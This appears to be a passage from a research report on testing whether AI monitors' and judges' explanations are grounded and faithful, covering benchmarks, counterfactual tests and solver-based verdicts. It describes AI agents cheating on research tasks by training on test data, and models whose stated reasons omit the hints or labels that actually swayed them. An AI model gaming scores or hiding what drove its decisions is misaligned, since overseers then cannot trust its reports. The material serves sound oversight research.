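The team first had two security experts read explanations that four models had written about 64 software flaws and their patched versions. Each flaw was a use-after-free, in which a program uses memory it has already released. According to the abstract, about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but the detailed results suggest that this figure applies only to Claude Sonnet 5. Depending on the model, 19% to 34% of explanations relied on something the code shown could not confirm, such as what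 a function elsewhere in the project does. Claude Sonnet 5 also cited outside knowledge, such as published reports of known flaws, in 44% of its explanations, and 61% of those claims were wrong. If the unconfirmable claims and the wrong ones never appeared in the same explanation, they would together affect about 61% of its explanations. The other models almost never cited outside knowledge, so their figure is at most about 28%.

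All four did much worse at naming the type of flaw, which they got right for only 3% to 16% of the vulnerable functions.

VERA's record has four parts:

- Scope: the relevant variables, and every operation that allocates, releases or uses memory
- Trace: the order of these operations on each path through the code, and the state of the memory after each one
- Findings: whether the trace contains each type of flaw
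- Conclusion: vulnerable or safe

In the team's example, a function removes an entry from a cache, releases the entry's memory and then writes the entry's name to a log. The last step is the flaw because it reads the name after the memory has been released. A model correctly called the function vulnerable but blamed an earlier line, because an outdated comment had led it to assume that removing the entry also released its memory. An AI judge that read the model's prose made the same mistake. To make this claim in the structured record, the model has to list the removal as an operation that releases memory. A program can detect that this is false and that the record omits the two real releases.

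VERA looks for eight types of failure. A program does most of the checks by comparing the record with the code, or one part of the record with another:

| Failure | Example | Checker | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong scope | The record leaves out a variable or an operation | Program | 53–68% |
| Outside assumption | The model assumes from a function's name that it releases memory | Language model | 20–100% |
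| Wrong state change | The record marks memory as released where nothing releases it | Program | 100% |
| Alias error | Two variables point to the same memory, but the record marks only one as released | Language model | 17–100% |
| Incomplete trace | The trace skips a release between two other steps | Program | 59–71% |
| Invented path | The trace follows a path that the record never declared | Program | 100% |
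| Dead code | The trace depends on a line that can never run | Program | 44–91% |
| Inconsistent verdict | The record finds no flaw but concludes "vulnerable" | Mostly program | 100% |

The last column comes from about 2,800 records that the team corrupted on purpose, so they knew what the error was in each one. They made 13 kinds of change, such as deleting a step, adding a variable that isn't in the code or flipping the verdict. The ranges cover five types of software flaw and, for the two checks that use a language model, three judge models.

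An operator could test any checker of structured explanations this way without paying experts to label errors. For the branch monitor, a script could corrupt sound explanations by swapping a branch name, citing a command that doesn't exist, or changing "merged" to "unmerged".

The program raised false alarms on at most 5% of these records for any check. When the team had a language model do all eight checks, false alarms reached 38%. But Mistral Large was better at finding scope errors and incomplete traces. It caught 94% to 100% of them, with false alarms of 2% or less, while the program missed about a third or more. Combining the program with a language model would probably work best. The test also favors the program, because the planted errors are the kinds of structural error the team designed it to find. To check that real errors are similar, the team had three models list any mistakes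 they saw in 3,000 uncorrupted records, and nearly all of the mistakes fit the eight types.

### How much a free-form judge misses

The team then compared VERA with an AI judge that read a free-form explanation and looked for errors. The team reports that this judge missed 87% of the errors that VERA's program found. In one case, the judge found nothing wrong with a record that set a variable to null, used it in the next step and then described the code as free of null-pointer errors.

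The 87% is not a reliable estimate of the share of all real errors that such a judge misses, because VERA's findings served as the answer key and no human confirmed them. The judge also read a free-form explanation, while VERA read a separate structured record by the same model, so some of the errors VERA found may not have been in the text the judge saw.

The study's comparison of whole records also points to a lower figure. VERA and the judge both found an error in 20% to 38% of cases, depending on the judge model, and disagreed on 55% to 72%. If VERA alone found an error in every disputed case, the judge missed 59% to 78% of the cases VERA flagged, which is the most it could have missed.

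Giving the judge a list of the eight failure types didn't solve the problem. With the list, the judge reported missing steps in 76% to 97% of explanations, compared with 26% for VERA. It found an inconsistent verdict in at most 5%, compared with 65% for VERA.

Structured records have two drawbacks. First, models don't always produce a usable one. Five of the six models in the main test did so at least 97% of the time, but Nemotron 3 Nano failed in about a quarter of cases. Second, someone has to define the states and operations for each kind of harm. This seems feasible for deletions in a repository, since a branch is either merged or unmerged and a command either matches it or doesn't, but it would be much harder for a policy against manipulation or harassment.

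### Making the monitor name the exact step

In a localization test, the monitor must name the exact harmful steps. Evaluators compare its answer with steps they already know to be harmful, so a vague or lucky flag gets no credit.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HackBench, a benchmark built from 169 records of AI agents doing machine learning research. In every record, the agent cheats to raise its score, for example by training on the test data. Half of the records have more than 264 commands, and typically only one command is part of the cheating.

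In 41 of the records, the agent cheated without any intervention by the researchers, and people confirmed the cheating. For the other 128, a language model inserted cheating commands into a real record and changed the later outputs to match. Two other models then checked the result, and people settled their disagreements. Because the researchers know which commands they inserted, they can score the answers exactly:

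- Precision = harmful commands named ÷ all commands named
- Recall = harmful commands named ÷ all harmful commands
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If five commands are harmful and a monitor names four, three of them correctly, its precision is 75%, its recall is 60% and its F1 is 67%.

Claude Opus 5 had the best average F1, 65%, with a precision of 70% and a recall of 73%. GPT-5.6 Sol found nearly as many of the harmful commands (69%), but only 55% of the commands it named were harmful, and its F1 was 53%. Its recall may be somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues used the same model to find candidates for the 41 natural cases, so cheating it can't detect would be missing from that part of the test. HackBench contains no honest records, so it doesn't show how often a monitor would flag an agent that had done nothing wrong.

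Evaluators have to decide which step counts as the correct answer. Under the labeling guide in *OpenClawBench* (2026), it is the earliest step at which someone could still have prevented the problem, even if the visible failure comes later. In the branch example, that could be the step where the agent chose the search pattern rather than the step where it ran the deletion command. Naming the deletion isn't wrong, but it helps the agent less in fixing the mistake.

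Identifying the wrong step can be much harder than noticing that something is wrong. *Beyond the Answer Key* (Mazdarani and Toxtli, 2026) tested how well three small open models check solutions to simple equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. GPT-OSS 20B located errors almost perfectly when the solutions took the usual route. When valid but unusual steps were added, such as doubling both sides, it still rejected about 72% of the solutions that contained an error, but it named the first wrong step in only about 24%. It also rejected 76% of the correct solutions, and the other two models rejected 84% and 85%. The models apparently often mistook unfamiliar steps for errors.

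### What the checker should not know

An explanation checker needs the record, the policy and the explanation. It should not be given information about whether the verdict was right, since this can affect how it assesses the reasoning.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues demonstrated this in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), using 237 step-by-step solutions that AI models wrote for hard physics questions. They used labels from physicists and other models to identify the first false step in each flawed solution. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer and 24 reached the right answer despite a false step. Those 24 resemble cases where a monitor gives a correct verdict but a wrong explanation.

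Eight AI models then looked for errors, with and without the correct answer. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed, was 64% without the answer and 80% with it. Almost all of the improvement in finding errors came from solutions with a wrong answer, of which the models flagged 30 percentage points more. They flagged 8 points fewer of the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step (95% interval from 20 fewer to 3 more). A rule that only compared final answers would have a balanced accuracy of 89% without flagging any of those 24 solutions.

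The researchers then told seven of the models that a flawed solution's wrong answer was correct. The share of flawed solutions the models flagged fell by 39 percentage points compared with when they were given no answer. In 177 cases, a model had earlier identified the exact false step without seeing any answer. When told the wrong answer was correct, it passed the solution in 98 of those cases. More capable models were just as vulnerable. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the flawed solutions when given no answer and 19% when given the false one.

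The lie also worked in the other direction. Flags on sound solutions rose by 58 points when the researchers presented a wrong answer as correct. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the model made up an error at a particular step in the middle of the reasoning, where the labels showed none, to fit its verdict that the conclusion was wrong.

A checker may therefore overlook the imaginary database if it learns that the block in version A was correct, or invent a fault in an accurate explanation if it learns that a user won an appeal. In their prompt, Yeadon and colleagues told the models that they would not learn whether the final answer was correct. An operator can do the same, and should save the checker's answer before revealing any outcome.

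The checker should see the evidence but not anyone's conclusion about the verdict. It needs the state of the repository to test the explanation, because that state shows what the command would have deleted.

The 24 solutions are too few to show how much a true answer helps or harms, and only two of them had an error that undermined the main argument. The experiments with false answers are much stronger evidence, because the solutions stayed the same and only the supposed answer changed. False answers also occur outside experiments. The researchers examined 99 benchmark questions and found that 16 had a defective reference answer.

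### Do bad explanations predict wrong verdicts?

If bad explanations tended to accompany wrong verdicts, an operator could use explanation checks to choose which verdicts to review again. Two studies from 2026 reach very different results on whether they do.

Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, estimate the confidence of AI judges that decide whether a source supports a claim. The judge breaks its task into small checks and writes out the result of each. VERDI then measures three things in this text, without calling the judge again:

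- The share of steps whose conclusion agrees with the final verdict
- The share of claims on the majority side, so that an even split gives 50%
- The share of quoted text that really appears in the source

It also counts words, quotations, negations and hedges such as "partially". A logistic regression, fitted on verdicts that people have labeled as right or wrong, combines all of these into a confidence score. The AUROC here is the chance that a right verdict gets a higher score than a wrong one:

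| Judge | News summaries | Encyclopedia claims | Scientific claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Three Qwen3.5 models | 0.64–0.68 | 0.56–0.70 | Not tested |

The scores range from barely better than chance to very good. At the job site Indeed, where the researchers work, an AI judge checks AI-written statements about jobs and applicants. On three of these checks, VERDI would send 18% to 23% of GPT-5.4 mini's verdicts to a person and catch 71% to 88% of the errors. On the check of job posting details, about 62% of the verdicts sent to a person were wrong, compared with about 16% of all verdicts. These results are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers used the threshold that worked best.

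VERA's results look nothing like this. Its program found flaws about equally often behind right and wrong verdicts:

| Failure | Behind right verdicts | Behind wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scope | 51% | 48% |
| Invented path | 23% | 22% |
| Incomplete trace | 31% | 31% |
| Wrong state change | 39% | 39% |
| Inconsistent verdict | 64% | 59% |

An operator who re-examined verdicts with inconsistent records would find slightly fewer errors than one who picked verdicts at random. But in one of Indeed's checks, a similar kind of inconsistency predicted errors well. On average, 93% of the judge's steps agreed with its verdict when the verdict was right, compared with 69% when it was wrong.

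One reason for the difference is how the verdict depends on the claims. In Indeed's task, a statement fails if any of its claims lacks support, so a mistake about one claim can easily make the verdict wrong. In VERA's records, many flaws don't affect the verdict. For example, a model can fail to list a variable and still be right about the code.

VERA's test data probably matter too, because every vulnerable function has a patched version that looks almost the same. A model that reacts to the general look of the code will often give both versions the same verdict, so it will be right about one and wrong about the other, with the same bad reasoning for both. In 57% of 777 such pairs, both records had an inconsistent verdict. Ordinary traffic isn't paired this way, so explanation flaws could be more informative there.

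Qi and colleagues fitted their score to predict wrong verdicts, while VERA reports only whether a record has a flaw. VERA's agreement figures imply that it found at least one flaw in more than 90% of records, and a warning that appears on nearly every case can't help anyone choose which ones to review.

VERDI's success also comes partly from measures that don't check explanations. On Indeed's data with GPT-4.1 mini, simple counts of words, hedges, negations and quotations had an AUROC of 0.84, while the three measures of reasoning had 0.72. The judge seems to write differently when a case is hard, which is useful even if every claim it makes is true. On encyclopedia claims, the two sets of measures did about equally well. Qi and colleagues report that the simple counts don't carry over to other tasks, so an operator would have to refit them for each task.

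### Deciding which verdicts to re-examine

Operators can test whether an explanation check predicts errors in their own monitor. They need a sample of verdicts that people have labeled right or wrong, so they can compare how often explanations fail the check in each group.

Suppose 150 of 1,000 verdicts are wrong. If the explanations for 70% of the wrong verdicts and 10% of the right ones fail the check, it selects 105 wrong verdicts and 85 right ones for review. About 55% of these are wrong, compared with 15% in a random sample, so reviewing them finds errors much faster. If 60% of the explanations in both groups fail, the check selects 600 verdicts, of which 15% are wrong, the same as in a random sample. The operator should compare the failure rates for wrong and right verdicts separately for flags and passes. This may be impossible for passes, since some monitors, including the one for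 Claude Code, explain only what they flag.

The check is most likely to be useful when the verdict follows from a few claims, the record can settle those claims, and most explanations pass. A failed claim matters more when the verdict depends on it. If the monitor gets the time of a command wrong, the verdict is probably unaffected, but if the only claim that justifies the block is false, the verdict has lost its stated support and someone should review the case.

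Reviewers who find that the claim justifying a block is false should not automatically reverse the block. The claim is false in both version A and version C, but the block is right in A and a false alarm in C. Reviewers can tell these cases apart only by working out what the command would have deleted.

A sound explanation should not exempt a verdict from review either. In 59% of VERDI's errors on encyclopedia claims, at least 80% of the judge's steps agreed with its wrong verdict. The judge had typically misread the evidence and then reasoned consistently from the misreading. To catch such errors, the operator also has to review a random sample of the verdicts whose explanations passed the check.

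## Testing whether an explanation gives the real cause of the verdict

In version B of the branch example, the explanation truthfully cites the colleague's unmerged branch, but the word "force" triggered the block. The explanation would pass every check against the record.

Reading the explanation more carefully wouldn't help. Another monitor could block the command because of the colleague's branch and write the same explanation. The two monitors would differ only in how they treat other commands, so an operator would have to test them on those to tell them apart. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) attributes the problem to hidden influences, such as a bias from training, that can affect both the decision and the explanation. A model can decide because of the bias and still write a sensible justification that never mentions it.

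### Changing the cited fact and an omitted one

The operator changes the fact that the explanation cites, leaves everything else alone and runs the monitor again. Then the operator does the same with a fact that the explanation omits. For version B, suppose 50 runs on each of four commands give these results:

| Branches the command deletes | Contains "force"? | Blocked, out of 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
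| The colleague's and the user's own | Yes | 48 |
| Only the user's own | Yes | 47 |
| The colleague's and the user's own | No | 3 |
| Only the user's own | No | 2 |

Sparing the colleague's branch, which the explanation cites, lowers the block rate only from 96% to 94%. Removing "force", which the explanation omits, lowers it from 96% to 6%. The 95% interval for the 2-point drop runs from about −7 to +11 percentage points, so the branch could have a small effect, but not one large enough to account for the blocks.

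Repeated runs are necessary because many monitors are partly random. If a monitor blocks a command 60% of the time, two runs on the same input will disagree 48% of the time. An operator who ran each version once could easily mistake such a disagreement for an effect of the change.

Some operators remove the randomness by making the model always choose the most likely next word, but then 50 runs may just give the same result 50 times. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that even removing a comma can change a model's output, so the operator should make each change in several ways, for instance with different branch names. The operator should also include some changes that shouldn't matter, to measure how much the block rate moves without a relevant change.

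The altered case also has to look natural. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that odd text can cause unrelated behavior, such as a refusal, and that a model may fall back on general knowledge when a tester deletes words. Some models still predict a text's sentiment after testers remove every word that expresses it. Changing the command to target one of the user's own branches is therefore a better test than blanking out the colleague's branch.

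An explanation can't be faithful if it cites a fact that the monitor never received. Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code, for example, wouldn't receive the list of branches. If it wrote that a branch was unmerged, it could at best be reporting a guess, and changing the branch's real status wouldn't change the monitor's input.

To score a monitor over many cases, *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* compares whether each change altered the decision with whether the new explanation mentions it. Suppose an operator makes 100 changes, each in a different case. Thirty alter the verdict, and the explanation mentions the change in 24 of those. Seventy don't alter it, and the explanation mentions the change in 14 of those. The phi coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no data, is

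φ = (24 × 56 − 6 × 14) ÷ √(30 × 70 × 38 × 62) ≈ 0.57

A perfect match gives a score of 1, and no relationship gives 0. A monitor can't get a high score by mentioning every fact in every explanation, because its mentions would then be unrelated to the effects.

The operator can also have the monitor propose the change. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks models for the smallest edit to an input that would reverse their own prediction, then checks whether the edit works. The monitor in version B would presumably propose sparing the colleague's branch, and the block would remain after that edit. The study separately compares the edits with the evidence people consider relevant. A monitor that proposed deleting "force" would pass the first check and fail the second, because it would be right about its own behavior but have a bad reason for the block.

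### Hints that models use but don't mention

Most experiments on faithfulness have used hints. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews the main ones. Turpin and colleagues (2023) added biasing features to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features shifted the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues (2023) altered the reasoning by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. Answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. Chen and colleagues (2025) gave two reasoning models six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

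Young repeated the last of these experiments on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of the six kinds of hint, all pointing to the same wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the model's reasoning acknowledged depending on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it was only weakly related to the size of the model.

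Models usually acknowledged hints that involved breaking a rule, such as an answer key obtained without permission (79.4%). They less often acknowledged a professor's opinion (53.9%) or a claim that they had chosen the hinted answer before (35.5%). The last result is a concern for layered monitors, because if a second stage is told that the first flagged a case, the flag may sway its verdict without appearing in its explanation. An operator can test for this by adding a false statement that an earlier check flagged the command.

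These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgment. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its rate in the earlier one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for acknowledgment. A different grading method, which accepted any matching keyword and sent the remaining cases to three AI judges, raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the rate rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. Models evidently often mentioned the professor but wrote as if they had reached the answer on their own.

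A keyword search found mentions of the hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young concludes that the models suppress the acknowledgment, but the prompt only told them to select an answer, so they had little reason to mention a hint. Either way, an operator who keeps only a monitor's short final explanation may be discarding the best evidence of what influenced its verdict.

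AI judges that compare two texts and give a short reason are closer to monitors. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six older models pairs of answers or stories with invented labels, such as "written recently (in 2025)" and "written a long time ago (in 1950)". They then swapped the labels and left the texts in place. GPT-4o chose the first answer to factual questions 30 percentage points more often when it had the 2025 label, and never mentioned the date in its reasons. When Claude 3 Haiku judged stories, the difference was 71 points, and it never mentioned the date either. A general preference for the first text would not produce these differences, because the texts kept their positions.

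The study also found explanations that cited labels with almost no effect on the verdict. When judging factual answers, Qwen3-235B mentioned the supposed author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, but swapping the ethnicity labels moved its choices by only 3 points. An auditor who relied on which labels the explanations mentioned would have wrongly concluded that ethnicity strongly influenced Qwen3-235B, and would have missed GPT-4o's preference for recent dates.

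### Identical texts with different labels

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, measured separately how irrelevant labels affect verdicts and explanations. Five small open models compared two summaries of the same document and could declare a tie. In most tests, a language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither should have won. The researchers kept the summaries fixed and changed the labels:

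- **No labels**
- **"True" labels**, which attributed the first summary to a language model and the second to an older summarizing program
- **Swapped labels**
- **Meaningless labels**, which looked credible but carried no information

The "true" labels were accurate only for other pairs, in which each kind of system had written one summary. With a simple prompt that asked for a verdict and a brief explanation, the judges preferred the first summary this many times out of 1,000:

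| Judge | No labels | "True" labels | Swapped labels | Meaningless labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Adding labels clearly changed the verdicts. But a judge that favored summaries labeled as a language model's work should have switched to the second summary when the labels were swapped, and none did. On the measure that Marioriyad and colleagues used, the difference between the two label orders, the label's content moved Gemma by 20 points, Llama by 10 and the other three by nothing. (Mistral and Zephyr chose the first summary every time under both orders, which could hide a small effect.)

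A preference for the first-listed summary could therefore explain much of the shift, but only if the judges have that preference just when labels are present, since they split almost evenly without them. Qwen's strong preference for the second summary under meaningless labels doesn't fit this explanation. Tapwal and colleagues write that they randomized the order of presentation. If the counts refer to particular summaries rather than positions, neither the labels nor the position explains why the same summary won under both label orders. Testing every label in every position would settle the question.

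To measure changes in the explanations, Tapwal and colleagues took cases where the verdict was the same with and without labels. They converted each explanation to a vector and computed

drift = (1 − cosine similarity) ÷ 2

which is 0 for identical explanations and 1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions. The average drift was about 0.75 to 0.81 for all five judges. By this measure, the judges had largely rewritten their explanations although their verdicts had not moved. An operator who tracked only verdicts would have called the monitor stable in these cases.

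The size of the drift is doubtful, however. A drift of 0.75 implies a cosine similarity of −0.5, which would be very unusual for two explanations about the same summaries, so the figure may come from a different formula. Also, no measurement shows how much a trivial edit to the prompt would have changed the wording, so some of the rewriting may have nothing to do with the labels' meaning.

Another measure was how often an explanation resembled a description of the favored label more than a description of the other label. This happened in about 43% of cases for Mistral, 25% to 35% for Llama and at most 10% for the rest. Every explanation will resemble one description slightly more than the other, so these shares are hard to interpret without the same measurement on unlabeled cases.

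The judges had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, the only task was comparing summaries, and the paper gives no confidence intervals, so the results are weak evidence about how large these effects are in current monitors. The design is more useful than the results because an operator can attach irrelevant labels to a command, such as the name of the team that wrote it, and measure separately how much the verdicts and the explanations change.

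### When two facts are each enough for a block

Changing one fact at a time can wrongly condemn a true explanation. Suppose a command would delete a colleague's unmerged branch and also turn off logging, and that the monitor blocks either action. It explains the block by citing the branch. This time the explanation is faithful, but the tests give these results:

| Deletes the colleague's branch? | Turns off logging? | Blocked, out of 50 runs |
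|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 49 |
| No | Yes | 48 |
| Yes | No | 48 |
| No | No | 2 |

Sparing the branch barely changes the block rate, just as in version B, so an operator who stopped there would call the explanation false. But the verdict is overdetermined, meaning that more than one fact is sufficient for it. Removing both facts lowers the block rate to 4%, and restoring only the branch deletion raises it back to 96%, so the cited fact is enough by itself. In version B, by contrast, the deletion without "force" led to a block in only 3 of 50 runs.

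Testing every combination of ten suspected facts would take 1,024 versions of the command. A shorter method is to remove all ten and then restore each one by itself, which takes 12 versions including the original. This finds every fact that is enough on its own to lead to a block, but misses facts that do so only in combination.

Overdetermination can be common when a policy has many separate prohibitions. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, converted seven real rule systems into programs and counted the reasons for every possible denial. In a simplified version of the US food assistance rules, 2,176 of 3,108 denials had at least two reasons. For public housing, 2,204 of 2,292 did. These counts weight every combination of facts equally, so they don't measure how often denials of real applicants have multiple reasons.

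In one of Arunkumar V's cases, a family was over the asset limit for public housing and also owned a suitable home, and either fact alone was enough to bar them. A model correctly explained that their assets were too high, but reducing them would not have changed the decision. In general, a set of changes can reverse a denial only if it affects at least one fact in every reason for the denial. If all the reasons share a fact, changing that fact can be enough, as in the access rules Arunkumar V adapted from a GitHub example.

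A failed test can be hard to interpret. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tested language models that decide whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. When a model rejected a patient, a second model edited the patient's record to remove every reason given for the rejection. A third model checked the edit, and the first model then decided again. It reversed its decision in only 26.6% to 65.0% of cases, depending on the model and prompt.

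The study concludes that the stated reasons often didn't cause the rejections, but some rejections may have had another reason that the explanation left out. Asking one system to list everything that would have to change raised its rate from 48.9% to 57.7%, so incomplete lists probably account for part of the failure. A clinician who checked a sample of the edits also found only about 80% of them valid. To tell an incomplete explanation from a false one, the researchers would have to remove the other possible reasons and see whether the stated one is enough to cause a rejection.

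### Can a model know why it decided?

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt models' explanations of their own answers, as well as the usual tests of those explanations. They argue that a model generates its explanation through the same process as its answer, without access to how it reached that answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the decision. And many tests assume that each part of the input contributes independently, which is false when any one of several parts would have been enough to produce the verdict.

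These objections are mostly reasons to improve the tests. A tester can repeat runs to address randomness, try harmless rewordings to see how sensitive the monitor is to its prompt, and test facts in combination to avoid assuming that they are independent. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves accept that if a verdict stays the same after a tester masks the cited facts, this can be evidence against the explanation.

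Wang argues that a model should get credit for explaining a person's decision only if its account passes a test that a mere narrator would fail. The same standard works for monitors. An operator can give a second model the case and the monitor's verdict and ask it to write the explanation. If the second model's explanations predict the monitor's behavior as well as the monitor's own do, the monitor's explanations are not evidence that it has special knowledge of its reasons.

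Some models do pass tests of this kind. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, a model's own explanations helped observers predict its answers more than another model's explanations did. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) reports more direct evidence. Researchers trained language models to give particular weights to different attributes when making a choice, then asked the models to describe those weights. Because the training had set the weights, the researchers could check the descriptions, and they were accurate. Further training made the descriptions more accurate, including for complex decisions that the models had not been trained to make.

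This is hard to reconcile with the view that models have no usable access to how they decide. A model might still reach its answer indirectly, for instance by imagining several choices and inferring from them how much weight it gives each factor. An operator could rely on that answer as long as it correctly predicted what the model would do.

The result doesn't show that a monitor's explanations are faithful. A model explaining a choice with a known list of attributes has a clear question to answer. A monitor reads a long record in which any detail might affect the verdict, and both the monitor and its operator may fail to consider a word like "force" as a possible cause.

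Training could reduce this problem. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* proposes using the test itself as the training signal, so that a model learns to mention the changes that altered its decision and omit the rest. A single case gives a noisy signal, because the decision may have changed by chance. An operator who tries this should reserve some kinds of change for testing. Otherwise the monitor may simply learn to mention the kinds it saw in training.

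These studies show that explanations can be faithful for some decisions, but nobody should assume that they are. An operator who needs to rely on a monitor's explanations has to test that monitor on the kinds of cases it judges.

### Locking the evidence before the verdict

Another approach is to build the monitor so that its verdict has to depend on its stated reasons. Tapwal and colleagues tested a procedure they call Proof-Before-Preference:

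1. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and cites the passages that support them. It may not give a verdict yet.
2. The system locks the notes so that the judge can't revise them.
3. The judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes.
4. The system adds up the scores to get the verdict.

Labels hardly affected these verdicts. The judges declared a tie in 82% to 94% of comparisons without labels, and in nearly the same share with any kind of label. In another test, the judges first saw swapped labels and then learned the "true" ones. They changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts with the simple prompt and 5% to 22% with the new procedure.

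The order of the steps seems to matter more than the use of criteria. Criteria alone may just give a judge more ways to justify a preference. When the judges considered the same four criteria without locking their notes, padding one summary with redundant text moved the verdicts toward it by 9 to 14 percentage points. The shift was 4 to 11 points with the simple prompt and at most 2 with locked notes.

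The high share of ties makes the procedure look better than the results justify. Ties were the right answer for these pairs, but a judge that always declared a tie would also be unaffected by labels, and it would be useless for picking the better summary. Tapwal and colleagues don't report whether the procedure still recognizes a summary that really is better. A monitor has to allow or block a command, so the operator would also need a rule for ties.

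Locking also can't correct the notes. The judge can see the labels while it writes the notes, so a label may influence which passages it cites. In version B, the word "force" could prompt the monitor to search for a danger, find the colleague's branch and write an accurate note about it. The verdict would then follow from the note, but the monitor might not have written the note without seeing "force". The scores are also a weak point, because only an instruction keeps the judge from considering things outside the notes.

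### Deriving the verdict by rules

VERDICT, the system in *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales*, uses a solver rather than a language model to choose the verdict. A solver is a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. First, a language model translates a trial's requirements and a patient's record into formal conditions and marks each one as observed in the record, filled in by a policy for missing data, or unresolved. The solver then derives the verdict and finds the smallest set of facts that would have to change to reverse it. Finally, a language model puts the result into prose.

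In the branch example, an operator might write a rule blocking any command that deletes another person's unmerged branch without permission. The model would fill in who owns each branch, whether it is merged and what the user allowed. No rule refers to "force", so the word can't affect the verdict directly. If the command would also turn off logging, the solver would list both facts, because changing only one wouldn't reverse the block. VERA checks a model's structured record but still has the model produce the verdict, which the record often contradicts. The record and verdict can't conflict when a solver derives one from the other.

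The rules didn't reduce accuracy. On 363 pairs of patients and trials, VERDICT with GPT-5 mini had an F1 of 0.828, compared with 0.776 for the best system that used the same model without a solver. VERDICT also applied its policy for missing data consistently, whereas language models given the relevant policy for each requirement reached the verdict that the policy implied only 71% to 81% of the time.

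The guarantee covers only the steps after the translation. If the model misreads the record, the solver will correctly derive a wrong verdict from the wrong facts. The word "force" could lead the model to record a merged branch as unmerged, and the fault in version B would then be hidden in the translation. An operator should therefore run the intervention tests on the recorded facts as well as on the verdict, by changing one word and checking whether the model still records the same facts.

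Missing information caused more disagreements than misreading did. VERDICT disagreed with the benchmark on 59 of the 363 pairs. In 31 of these, it had filled in missing facts differently from the benchmark, and in 14 the benchmark used a broader standard than strict eligibility. Misread text accounted for 10, or 2.8% of all pairs.

When a fact stays unresolved, the solver looks for any value that would make the patient eligible. It classified a 65-year-old man as eligible for a trial on blood clots in the lungs when the record confirmed only that he met the age limit, and a dozen other items still needed confirmation at a visit. This is reasonable for screening, where a doctor checks the patient later. A monitor that worked this way would allow a deletion whenever it couldn't establish that a branch was unmerged, so its operator has to decide explicitly how it handles unknown facts.

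Locked evidence is easier than explicit rules to apply to policies that can't be reduced to exact conditions, such as a ban on harassment, but it leaves the scoring to the model. Explicit rules remove the model's discretion over scoring. They suit deletions and permissions, where the operator can list the relevant facts in advance and each fact has a definite value.

### When faithfulness matters

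A grounded explanation is enough when someone only needs to judge the case at hand. A reviewer deciding whether to let the branch command run needs to know that it would delete a colleague's unmerged work. Version B's explanation includes this fact, so the reviewer will reach the right decision whatever triggered the block. The blocked user also needs mainly the facts and the policy to fix the command.

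Faithfulness matters when someone uses the explanation to predict or repair the monitor. An operator who believed version B's explanation might decide that another safeguard against deleting colleagues' branches was redundant and remove it. An operator who wanted fewer false alarms might rewrite the rule about unmerged branches, and the monitor would keep blocking harmless commands that contain "force". Faithfulness also matters when some factors are forbidden from influencing the verdict. If a monitor flags one team's commands more readily than another's, it can still justify each flag with accurate facts, and the bias would show only if someone changed the team's name and reran the monitor.

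Testing one explanation with four versions of a command and 50 runs of each takes 200 runs, so few operators could test the explanation for every flag. Operators can instead test a random sample, as well as any explanation they are about to use to change the rules or the training data.

The most useful explanation for debugging may be one that justifies the verdict badly. If the monitor in version B had written "blocked because the command contains the word 'force'", the operator would have known immediately what to fix, even though a reviewer would have learned nothing about the colleague's branch and might have released the command.

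## How explanations affect human reviewers

Operators often rely on human reviewers to catch a monitor's errors, and they add explanations to help them. An explanation can give a reviewer something to check, but it can also make a wrong verdict so convincing that the reviewer doesn't check it.

### Review without explanations

In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic tested how well people review commands without a monitor's verdict, as users must when auto mode is off. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

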